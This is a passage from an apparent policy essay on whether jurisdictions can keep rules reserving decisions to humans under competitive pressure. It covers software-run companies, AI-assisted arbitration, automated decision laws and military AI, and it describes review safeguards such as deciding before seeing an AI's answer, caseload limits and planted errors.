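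A jurisdiction can lower m by refusing to recognise what people obtain elsewhere. In the example, 30 of every 100 companies would register abroad if they could keep serving customers at home. If the jurisdiction barred foreign companies without a human director, and 25 of those 30 needed customers at home, only five would leave. That would lower m from 0.30 to 0.05, and the rule would survive. But the jurisdiction's own consumers would lose access to some foreign companies, and treaties may forbid it from refusing recognition.

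In the 1999 *Centros* case, the owners of a British company wanted to do all their business in Denmark without meeting Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register the company's branch. Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner later found a large increase in British registrations by entrepreneurs from other EU countries. In 2008 Germany introduced a type of company that needs only €1 of capital, compared with €25,000 for the usual type. After the UK left the EU, the *Centros* ruling no longer covered British companies, and in 2021 a Munich court held that a British limited company run from Germany no longer counted as a limited company there.

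The test takes other places' rules as given, but those can change too. Suppose two identical jurisdictions both have the rule, and 30 percent of the business would move to whichever drops it alone. Each jurisdiction's total, its business plus the value of the rule if it keeps it, would be:

| | The other keeps its rule | The other drops its rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps its rule | 110 | 80 |
| Drops its rule | 130 | 100 |

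Suppose two jurisdictions each have business worth 100 and value a rule reserving decisions to humans at 10. If only one drops the rule, more than 10 percent of the other's business moves to it. Each therefore does better by dropping the rule whatever the other does, so both end up with 100 when they could have had 110. An agreement to keep the rule would help both, unless a third jurisdiction stayed out and took the business. If only 5 percent of the business could move, a jurisdiction that dropped the rule alone would get 105 instead of 110, so neither would want to.

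Strict rules can also spread. New cars sold in California must meet its emission limits, and several other states have adopted the same limits. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" in 1995. The law professor Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because they can't give up European customers and find it cheaper to operate the same way everywhere.

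In both cases the rule applies to sales to people who stay where they are. Likewise, an insurer can't avoid a law that requires a doctor to review insurance refusals for patients in Arizona by registering in Nevada. By contrast, a rule about who may sit on a company's board applies where the company is registered, so the company can avoid it by registering elsewhere and still keep all its customers.

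### Companies without a human in charge

Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person. The UK has required at least one since 2008. Before then, a British company's board could consist entirely of other companies. The number of companies on the British register has roughly doubled since the change, so the stricter rule evidently didn't drive many away.

Competition between jurisdictions probably puts little pressure on a rule that only requires a company to name a human director, because complying costs very little. A company can hire a nominee, who lends their name to the post, for perhaps a few hundred pounds a year. The pressure would be much greater if the law required the director to spend 500 hours a year studying the company's decisions. At £100 an hour, that would cost £50,000, and many small companies would register elsewhere.

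Even Delaware's rule may be optional. Under the statute, a board manages the corporation unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate gives it no board and makes another company, BA 230 LLC, its manager. Delaware accepted the filing, and in August 2017 its website still listed the corporation as in good standing. Other scholars read the statute as LoPucki does, but Delaware's acceptance of the filing doesn't show that a court would uphold the arrangement.

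The law professor Shawn Bayern had already proposed a way to do without people altogether. It uses a limited liability company (LLC), a business whose owners, called members, set its rules in a private operating agreement. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) sets out four steps. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides. She transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the company, and then she resigns.

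The LLC could still own property, sign contracts and sue, so the software would have most of the practical benefits of legal personhood without any law making it a legal person. The software wouldn't need to be very intelligent. Bayern gives the example of a program that trades cloud computing, with a lawyer on retainer in case someone sues.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons." Bayern replied that the same statute allows an LLC to survive for a time without members, so the definition can't be decisive. New York sets a default time limit for finding a new member, but Virginia sets none.

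Bayern also describes two alternatives in case Scherer is right. The founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and resign from both, leaving each with a member. Or she could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members of an LLC and require 990 of them to agree before anyone could overrule the software. To be safe, she could pay 20 of them to vote no every time. The second arrangement would satisfy a rule that members must be human, even though those members could not in practice overrule the software.

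Scherer's objection is strongest against the LLC with no members, because a judge would have to accept something that hardly any legislator can have intended. It is weaker against the other two, since companies often own companies and many businesses require large majorities for major decisions. The idea could matter even if no court settles the general question. Bayern argues that if one state allowed such a company, the others would almost certainly recognise it under current law.

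### Whether states could prevent such companies

Bayern thinks legislatures could ban software-run companies by simply amending their LLC laws, but LoPucki believes that competition for registrations makes this practically impossible. If a state banned them, founders would register elsewhere, and the state would lose fees and look unfriendly to business. An existing company could leave by selling its assets to a new foreign company, or by merging or converting into one. Of the eight foreign jurisdictions LoPucki surveyed, only China and Japan allowed none of these methods.

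Software can also copy itself. LoPucki imagines a program that sets up a company in each of ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of banning such companies. On average, one of the ten companies would survive. If the jurisdictions decided independently, the chance that at least one company would survive would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. But governments often react to the same events. If a scandal led them all to make the same choice, the chance would be only 10 percent.

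A ban would also be hard to enforce, because many governments don't know who controls the companies they register. LoPucki describes an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 incorporation services in 181 countries. Almost half of the services that replied didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none.

LoPucki's prediction has had one partial test. He cited an estimate that a bill in Congress to make companies disclose their real owners had a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress passed a version of it in January 2021, and companies had to start reporting in 2024. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. LoPucki was too pessimistic about whether Congress would act, but he was right that disclosure would be hard to establish.

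The federal government is still the most obvious answer to his argument. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, contends that Delaware's lawmakers worry more about Congress than about other states, because Congress can take over any issue that becomes important enough. If a federal rule required every company to have a human in control, founders could avoid it only by going abroad. Banks could make that less attractive by refusing accounts to companies without an identifiable human owner.

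State legislators have also been more willing to restrict AI than LoPucki expected. Four states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, and Ohio's bill would void the appointment of an AI director. But these states earn little from registering companies from elsewhere, so they risk little revenue by adopting strict rules. Delaware, which has much more revenue at stake, is exploring more permissive rules.

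In 2025 Delaware's legislature asked the state's AI commission to design a sandbox, or supervised testing programme, for AI agents in corporate governance. Senator Stephanie Hansen said this would put Delaware "ahead of other states" (Delaware News). According to Government Technology, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that "human touches" in the current rules probably prevent an AI agent from forming an LLC, and asked whether the state should allow it. By December a subcommittee was drafting a framework (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). A draft bill from June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would establish the sandbox and an "Artificial Intelligence Company Act."

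Hansen's remark is good evidence that competition is one of Delaware's motives. It doesn't show that the state will stop requiring human directors, and a supervised test could lead to stricter or looser rules. Reyes (2021) writes that several other states had changed their business laws to accommodate businesses run entirely by code. Wyoming's 2021 law, for instance, lets the members of certain LLCs hand management to an algorithm.

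It is hard to find out whether a company with no humans behind it already exists. BA 230 Corporation has no board, but a law professor created it to prove a point. Wyoming's algorithmically managed LLCs normally have members. A company like Bayern's could look the same as any other on a public register, because operating agreements are private and Delaware doesn't require an LLC to name its members. As Bayern points out, a founder could also name a false member. A state could therefore gain or lose this kind of business without noticing.

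### Rivalry between states

Voters, legislators and judges can't switch to another country's rules by registering there. A German voter can't cast her ballot under Dutch law, and a person charged with burglary can't choose to be tried in a country with cheaper courts. For these offices m is close to zero, so the test predicts that governments will keep their human-only rules.

Governments could instead feel pressure to relax the rules because they fear falling behind one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that countries which rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may be at a serious disadvantage against countries that give more power to AI. Refusing to recognise a rival's AI-made decisions wouldn't remove this pressure, because the rival doesn't need that recognition to benefit from faster ministries or a stronger economy.

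History offers some support for the idea that rivalry changes how states govern. Frederick the Great's decrees against serfdom had little effect, but in October 1807, a year after Napoleon crushed Prussia's army at Jena, a new edict abolished it. The reformers wanted to draw on the people's energy to help the state recover. In that case rivalry improved the position of ordinary Prussians because the state needed them. If AI made people's work less necessary, the same fear of defeat could lead a government to rely on them less.

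The evidence about AI itself is thin. The Emirati plan for AI-assisted lawmaking and Shenzhen's drafting system both show that governments value speed, but heavy caseloads gave Shenzhen's judges a reason to want it regardless of what foreign courts were doing. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers no stronger evidence, such as a government that cited a rival as its reason for giving up a human-only rule, or a pattern of countries adopting AI faster the more they feared their neighbours.

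A state can also get most of AI's speed without changing who holds office. Suppose a law takes 300 days from proposal to adoption, of which the final vote takes one. If AI cuts the total by 70 percent, the law takes 90 days. Abolishing the vote would save one more day and probably cause an uproar. A government in a hurry would gain more by shortening the drafting, hearings and debate, but those are the stages when legislators can learn what a bill does and change it.

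Governments can count the companies that leave their registers, but they have no comparable way to measure the disadvantage of having slower courts or parliaments than a rival. A minister who wants to cut a debate short can always say that another country is moving faster, and her critics will find it hard to prove that a longer debate would have done no harm.

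## Where jurisdictions already differ: arbitration, automated decisions, prescribing and military force

If competition erodes human-only rules, it should do so first where people can choose which law applies to them. Companies can do this through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Their contract names a seat, the place whose law governs the arbitration, and neither company needs an office there. Lenders, patients and armies have much less choice. Yet in 2026 California tightened its arbitration rules, while the UK loosened a rule on automated decisions that lenders can't avoid by moving.

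### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association is a non-profit that administers private arbitrations. In November 2025 it launched an AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It now also offers the tool for other commercial disputes. Both sides must agree to use it, and a claim costs $2,500.

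The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its website set out a procedure in which each side files its arguments and documents online. Software summarises them, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The software also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list. It then identifies the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit, and writes an analysis of them, on which the arbitrator can comment. Finally, it drafts an award, the equivalent of a judgment, with brief reasons. The arbitrator may "approve, edit, or rewrite any part" of the draft before signing and issuing the award, which is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

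The American Arbitration Association says on its website that a human always decides the outcome, but under its rules the parties consent to the software making a "preliminary decision". These descriptions can both be accurate if the arbitrator is willing to depart from the draft. She has a better chance of doing so than a judge who receives a finished ruling, because she can correct the list of issues before the software writes anything. But the parties never see the software's analysis or draft, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, and they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify. They therefore can't tell whether she rewrote the draft or signed it without reading it.

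The association expected the tool to cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Its early results show that cases take 20 to 25 percent less time, a smaller saving than expected, and cost at least 35 percent less. One likely reason for the smaller time saving is that the software doesn't speed up the parties' own writing. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, their filings alone take 40 business days, or eight weeks.

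### Whether an arbitrator must be human

In domestic arbitration, French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator. If a contract names a company, the company may organise the arbitration but not decide the case. The French code doesn't extend this rule to international arbitration. The rule therefore applies where parties are least likely to arbitrate elsewhere, as the V and mR test would predict.

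Dutch law also requires arbitrators to be human. Japan's arbitration act doesn't specify, and neither does the New York Convention, the 1958 treaty under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign awards. In Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026), the law professor Pietro Ortolani points out that some countries let companies serve as arbitrators, so it is hard to argue that every legal system requires a human. But he doubts that this helps the case for AI arbitrators, because AI systems, unlike companies, aren't legal persons. If an AI system decided a case seated in the Netherlands, a Dutch court could set the award aside, and courts elsewhere could then refuse to enforce it.

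Choosing a more permissive seat would not remove the risk, because the winner has to enforce the award wherever the loser has assets. A court there can refuse if enforcement would violate that country's public policy, and the parties can't waive this ground for refusal by contract.

A human signature might not be enough either. Federico Ast, founder of the online dispute platform Kleros, argues in the same debate that an arbitrator who signs an AI draft without evaluating the case has cheated the parties of the judgment they chose. He would say the same of an arbitrator who left the decision to an intern. Ortolani thinks a court would refuse to enforce such an award on this ground only in an extreme case.

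In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) argues that US courts can't enforce an award that software made alone. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 doesn't define "arbitrator", so on his reading courts must give the word its ordinary meaning in 1925, which was a human decision-maker. The Act lets courts set aside an award because of an arbitrator's corruption, partiality or misconduct, and Evans thinks these grounds make sense only for people. He also cites a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that parties can't add to those grounds by contract, and reasons that they can't redefine "arbitrator" by contract either.

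Evans compares AI arbitration to an agreement to follow an astrologer or a coin toss. The agreement may bind the parties as a contract, but the result is not an award. A court will confirm an award almost without re-examining it, whereas a winner with only a contract has to sue for breach.

Imre Szalai, another law professor, makes the best-known opposing argument. The merchants who campaigned for the 1925 Act wanted quick, cheap procedures of their own choosing, and he thinks the Act's idea of arbitration is flexible enough to include AI. Evans replies that courts can't use a law's purpose to override its words.

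The 2008 case gives Evans only limited support, because it stopped parties from changing what a court does, while arbitration law has always left the choice of arbitrator largely to them. His argument from corruption and partiality is stronger, since a losing party who can't challenge an award on those grounds has very little protection. A court could probably recognise partiality in a program that one side had built, though. Evans deals separately with awards that a human makes with AI's help, so his argument doesn't rule out the AI Arbitrator.

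Courts have barely addressed such awards. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his case, but a federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. In 2026 a Canadian court set aside an award whose arbitrator had relied on material that AI had invented. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when it leaves no such obvious errors.

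### California's SB 574

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, after the two legislative chambers gave it final approval on 31 August by votes of 75–0 and 39–0. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. An arbitrator also may not rely on AI-generated information "outside the record without making appropriate disclosures to the parties beforehand" and, where practical, letting them comment. The law has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

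Earlier versions of the bill went further, and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) predicted that one of them would keep the AI Arbitrator out of California cases. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), the June version also banned arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence a decision, and made them responsible for every aspect of an award. The American Arbitration Association opposed that version unless the legislature amended it, warning that such safeguards could "inadvertently impede innovation". The legislature later removed both provisions. The committee's staff thought that much of the list merely restated the ban on delegation, so the change may matter less than it appears.

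It is unclear whether the AI Arbitrator complies with the final text. The association could argue that the arbitrator delegates nothing, because the parties assigned the preliminary decision to the software when they accepted the rules. An opponent would reply that weighing the evidence is part of an arbitrator's decision, and that the software does it first. The new section sets no penalty for a breach and doesn't void the resulting award. To overturn the award, a losing party who hasn't seen the software's draft would probably have to persuade a court that the arbitrator had exceeded her powers.

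The ban might also conflict with federal law. Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026) reports that a state senate analysis questioned California's power to regulate arbitrators in this way. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Law that a categorical ban could fail because the Supreme Court doesn't let states interfere with arbitration's "fundamental attributes".

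The legislature imposed less on the state's own judges. The June version of the bill would have required them to disclose any reliance on AI in researching or drafting a ruling. The final law only requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the courts, to revisit its existing standard on AI.

So California tightened its rule in the area where competition should have discouraged it most. One explanation is that a state loses little if some arbitrations move elsewhere, because it earns little from them, whereas Delaware earns a lot from company registrations. The law isn't yet in force, so it's too early to know how many arbitrations will move.

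### Automated decisions in the UK, the EU and California

Data protection law generally applies based on where the customer is, as Arizona's insurance rule does. A lender therefore can't escape it by moving its headquarters, but the UK loosened its rule anyway.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, which had allowed solely automated decisions with significant effects in only three situations. Since February 2026, organisations may generally let software make such decisions, but they must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

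Suppose a British lender's software refuses 10,000 loans. If 5 percent of applicants ask for a human, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal, staff would review 500 refusals and nobody would review the rest. Many of the unreviewed refusals may be correct, and a lender required to review all 10,000 might do it as quickly as Cigna's doctors did. But the new rule makes human review depend on whether applicants know they can ask and have the energy to do so.

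The Act is clearer than the rule it replaced on token human review. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", whereas regulators had previously only warned against token reviewers. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could loosen or tighten the rule without a new act.

The EU has moved less. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The list would keep the three existing grounds, but a company could use the contract ground even if a human could have made the decision. Regulators have treated that possibility as a reason to doubt that automation is necessary. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the change.

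The British government argued for the act partly on the grounds of economic growth, saying that the whole act, most of which has nothing to do with automated decisions, would be worth £10 billion to the economy over ten years. Requiring human review costs companies money even if they can't leave. The V and mR test leaves out this cost because it counts only the business that would move away.

Personal data can flow freely from the EU to the UK only while the European Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, which limited how far the UK could loosen its rules on automated decisions. In December 2025, after examining the new act, which allows automated decisions by default, the Commission renewed its finding of equivalence until 2031.

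California moved the other way. On the day he signed SB 574, Newsom also signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which is meant to make sure that "real people review automated employment actions" (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Tobey and colleagues note that no other US state has such a rule. The rule is unlikely to drive many employers away, because complying takes little time. A company that dismisses 50 Californians a year and spends an hour reviewing each case would save 50 hours of a manager's time a year by leaving the state.

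### Prescriptions in Utah and the federal challenge to state laws

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company that accepts certain conditions, and it did so for a start-up called Doctronic. A patient in Utah identifies herself, and the software checks her prescription history and asks about her health. It then either renews the prescription for $4 or refers her to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, but not controlled substances such as opioids.

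Doctronic has to carry malpractice insurance for the system, and doctors must review its first 250 renewals in each class of drug before it may act alone. Such a test detects common errors better than rare ones. If the software made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 100, and doctors recognised every mistake, there would be only an 8 percent chance that they found none in the 250 renewals. If it made one in every 1,000 renewals, the chance would be 78 percent.

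In most other states a company that did this would be practising medicine without a licence. Some states have also explicitly banned AI in related work, as Illinois did for therapy. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law, which allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law". A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025 would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration approved it.

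Utah's move only partly fits the theory of competition between states. A company can choose where to test its product, so a state that relaxes its rules first may attract investment. But the patient's location determines which state's rule applies, so Nevada doesn't lose patients to Utah's software. If the pilot goes well, the pressure on Nevada will come from its own residents, who may ask why they need an appointment for something that costs $4 in Utah. Nevada would then change its rule because of evidence, which is one of the benefits that supporters of such competition hope for.

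The federal government could override many of these differences. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California has passed new AI laws since the order. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes these laws as part of a growing tension in American AI governance.

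A federal override of state AI laws could affect new human-only rules more than old ones, because the House's version exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology. A law that lets only licensed practitioners prescribe doesn't mention AI and would probably have survived, while Illinois's ban on AI therapy, which singles AI out, might not have. Congress could stop states from undercutting one another's rules on who may run a company, but here it came close to removing the stricter states' rules instead.

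### Human control of military force

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't a treaty and provides for no inspections. It covers the decision to launch but not the software that detects an incoming attack or ranks the possible responses. A president with only a few minutes to decide would depend heavily on that software.

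After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to a broader promise that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's own account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to a December 2026 column by Catherine Thorbecke.

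Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the Lima statement, but "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who switches on a drone in the morning is involved in every strike it makes that day. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a human to approve each target. Without a written text, neither government can show that the other has promised anything stricter. The leaders' language has become more ambitious since 2024, but they have not made it binding.

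The nuclear promise may hold because each side would probably keep it anyway. A leader who automated nuclear launches would give up control over the most important decision a government can make. Automation would also bring little benefit, because both countries have missile submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack.

Conventional weapons are different because an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone, which makes the drone useless if it has to wait for human approval. An army that insisted on approval could lose to one that didn't, so neither side is likely to keep such a rule unless the other does. A mutual promise could help, but each side would need to know whether the other was keeping it.

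The two-jurisdiction example of competition for business shows why, if its numbers are read as yearly security. Each side gets 110 while both keep the rule. If one secretly drops it, that side gets 130 until the other finds out and drops it too, after which both get 100. The side that cheats therefore gets 20 a year more before discovery, and 10 a year less afterwards, than if both had kept the rule. If discovery takes one year, the gain is wiped out two years later. If it takes five, wiping out the gain takes another ten years, which is longer than most governments plan ahead.

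Past agreements suggest that inspection matters. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it. A rule requiring human approval for strikes is harder to inspect than either agreement, because a drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Records of who approved each strike, and when, would be better evidence than the drones themselves, but an opponent would also learn from them how the weapon chooses its targets.

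## Ways to make the human decision count

A legislature that keeps a human-only rule still has to decide how the human official will work. It can specify what she sees first, how long she has for each case, who else advises her and what happens if she never looked at the case. Most of these measures take time she could spend on other cases, so it helps to know how much time she has in total.

### A benefits office with 20 reviewers

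A benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month. Software recommends a result for each one, and 20 reviewers spend six hours a day checking claims, 20 days a month. Together they have 2,400 hours, or 144,000 minutes. If the software recommends refusing one claim in five, the office could use that time in several ways:

| What the reviewers check | Cases a month | Minutes per case | Cases no human sees |
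|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every case | 10,000 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Every refusal | 2,000 | 72 | 8,000 |
| A random 5 percent | 500 | 288 | 9,500 |

A reviewer can compare documents in fourteen minutes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state where experienced staff checked the income details in a food-assistance claim in under five minutes, and a broader check took about 7.5 minutes. With 288 minutes, a reviewer could also interview the claimant again and collect new evidence, as state auditors do each month for a random sample of these cases.

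But the 5 percent sample helps few claimants directly. If the software gets 500 of the 10,000 claims wrong and a 14-minute review catches 60 percent of the errors, full review corrects 300. The sample would contain about 25 errors, so even a reviewer who caught nearly all of them would correct only 24. The office would also learn that the error rate is probably between 3 and 7 percent, and it could trace the causes. The sample would do more good than full review only if it led to a fix that prevented more than 276 errors a month. Correcting one faulty formula might prevent that many, but no single fix would prevent hundreds of unrelated mistakes.

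The office can combine the two. If reviewers spend two hours on each of 500 random cases, they still have almost nine minutes for each of the others.

An office could also let software choose which cases its reviewers check. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, states that combined AI flags with risk scores typically met a federal accuracy target at about a seventh of the cost of using risk scores alone. Nobody has tested the simulation's assumptions on real case files, and the flags can't reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned. Reviewers who see only flagged cases also can't find what the software misses, so the office would still need to check a random sample.

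### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accept a machine's advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice.

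When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time if they saw its advice immediately, 27 percent if the researchers made them think first, and 49 percent if they had no AI. Across all the questions, however, the two groups with AI did about equally well (56 and 57 percent), and the group without it scored 42 percent. Thinking first therefore seems to have lost people nearly as many correct answers when the advice was right as it gained them when the advice was wrong.

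Later trials raised doubts about whether people keep their first judgment after seeing the AI's assessment. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66 percent of those who judged first were right, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen its assessment. But after those who judged first saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change their judgment, only 43 percent were right.

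An office that lets reviewers overwrite their first view could therefore lose most of the benefit. It could instead keep that view on file and send claims on which the reviewer and the software disagree to a second reviewer. If they disagreed on one claim in ten, the second reviews would use a tenth of the office's time.

Some studies suggest that designs meant to make people think can worsen automation bias, according to *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decision-making. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people partial explanations to make them work out the rest. This reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. In a small study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their initial answer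 were less likely to switch to the AI's, whether or not the AI was right.

The human's answer can also influence the AI's. In the diagnostic trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), clinicians who went first pasted their answers into an AI system that had instructions to analyse the case independently. The system showed signs of drawing on their answers anyway. An office that wants two independent opinions should keep the official and the AI from seeing each other's answers before giving their own.

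Clinicians took 57 to 92 seconds longer per case when they gave their view before seeing the machine's, depending on whether the researchers counted those who hadn't followed the instructions. At 92 seconds, the benefits office would need two more reviewers. This evidence makes it hard to justify hiring them to improve accuracy. The better argument for having reviewers go first is that a dated record of their view shows that a human formed an opinion the machine hadn't supplied.

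### Reasons for agreeing and limits on caseload

Poland's employment counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one, so agreeing was easier. Requiring a reason either way would remove that advantage. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But if each reason takes two minutes to write, the benefits office needs nearly three more reviewers. Reviewers could also use a language model to produce a plausible reason for any decision. Requiring them to name the document that settled the claim and the best evidence against their decision would at least give the claimant something specific to dispute.

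Limits on caseload have better support. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated, with an AI's help, the share of tumour cells in tissue. Under time pressure, the weight of the AI's advice in their final estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of their own first estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Los Angeles's main trial court handles up to 30,000 requests a year from debt collectors for judgment against people who haven't responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that court staff spend an average of four minutes on each. Of 188 requests the court had granted, it found that 4 percent had defects serious enough to rule out judgment altogether. Law students with up to ten minutes per case and no AI rejected 73 percent of cases with such defects. They also had a checklist, so the extra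 time may not be the only reason they rejected so many. Six more minutes per case would take the court up to 3,000 hours a year, less than two lawyers work in that time.

AI can save some of this time if people can check its work quickly. Students with a tool that quoted the relevant passage for each recommendation were 26 percent faster and about five percentage points more accurate than students without it.

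Without more staff, a cap creates a queue. If the benefits office guaranteed 20 minutes per claim, its reviewers could finish 7,200 claims a month, and the backlog would grow by 2,800 each month. Claimants would get more careful decisions, but some would go without money while they waited. Clearing every claim at that pace would take 28 reviewers.

### Rival drafts and independent staff

More time with a draft doesn't help a reviewer who needs an option that the draft leaves out. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises designs that make people think first, because these designs still explain only the machine's own choice. A second draft can supply an alternative, and a reviewer with the power to amend or reopen the question can ask for one that neither draft contains.

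A second system adds more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together found 93. He didn't count false alarms, which would take reviewers' time. In all seven errors that every system missed, he had deleted information, so a second system may not help a judge notice what the first draft left out.

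If the benefits office ran two systems, each wrong on 500 claims, reviewers could concentrate on the claims where the two disagreed. If the systems' errors were independent, they would disagree on 950 claims and both be wrong on only 25. If they shared half their errors, they would disagree on 500 claims and both be wrong on 250, which no reviewer would look at.

Another safeguard is to keep staff who can work without either system. In 1974 the US Congress created its own budget office so that it no longer had to rely on the president's for analysis. A benefits office could similarly have people decide 200 claims a month from scratch. At an hour each, this would occupy fewer than two full-time reviewers. It would keep their skills in use and make it easier to reject a draft, because someone could still write another.

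Changing the form of an AI's advice is easier. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* describes an experiment in which participants chose between calling the police and seeking medical help. A biased AI strongly influenced them when it told them what to do, but they kept to their own unbiased decisions when it only flagged a risk of violence.

### Planted errors

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards whether she spotted them. Managers learn how many threats each screener catches. The pictures also keep screeners used to finding weapons, which matters because people are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in half the images, and 30 percent when they appeared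 in one image out of 100.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends the same method for people who supervise AI, along with regular practice at the task without the machine. The benefits office could plant 200 wrong recommendations a month, ten for each reviewer, which would take 2 percent of its time. One month's results would be a poor measure of an individual, because a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors over the long run would catch six or fewer out of ten in about one month in eight. After a year, with 120 planted errors per reviewer, the office could judge each reviewer more fairly.

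Planted errors must never reach a claimant, so both the office and a court should plant them only in invented or closed cases. Reviewers may resent the tests, which also take time away from real claimants. A warning takes almost no effort, but the office can't use it to check whether reviewers are paying attention. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in simulated medical diagnosis.

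### Logs, proof and penalties

A log can record when a reviewer started on a file, which documents she opened and what she changed. It would have revealed Cigna's 1.2-second reviews without leaked spreadsheets. But it can't show whether she read a document or just left it open, and staff who know that managers count their clicks may click more without reviewing files more carefully.

Logs also threaten judges' independence. A government that knew which precedents a judge had opened and rejected could use this against her. The Chubut high court kept deliberation secret partly to protect this independence. In 2019, France made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict how they rule, out of concern about such scrutiny.

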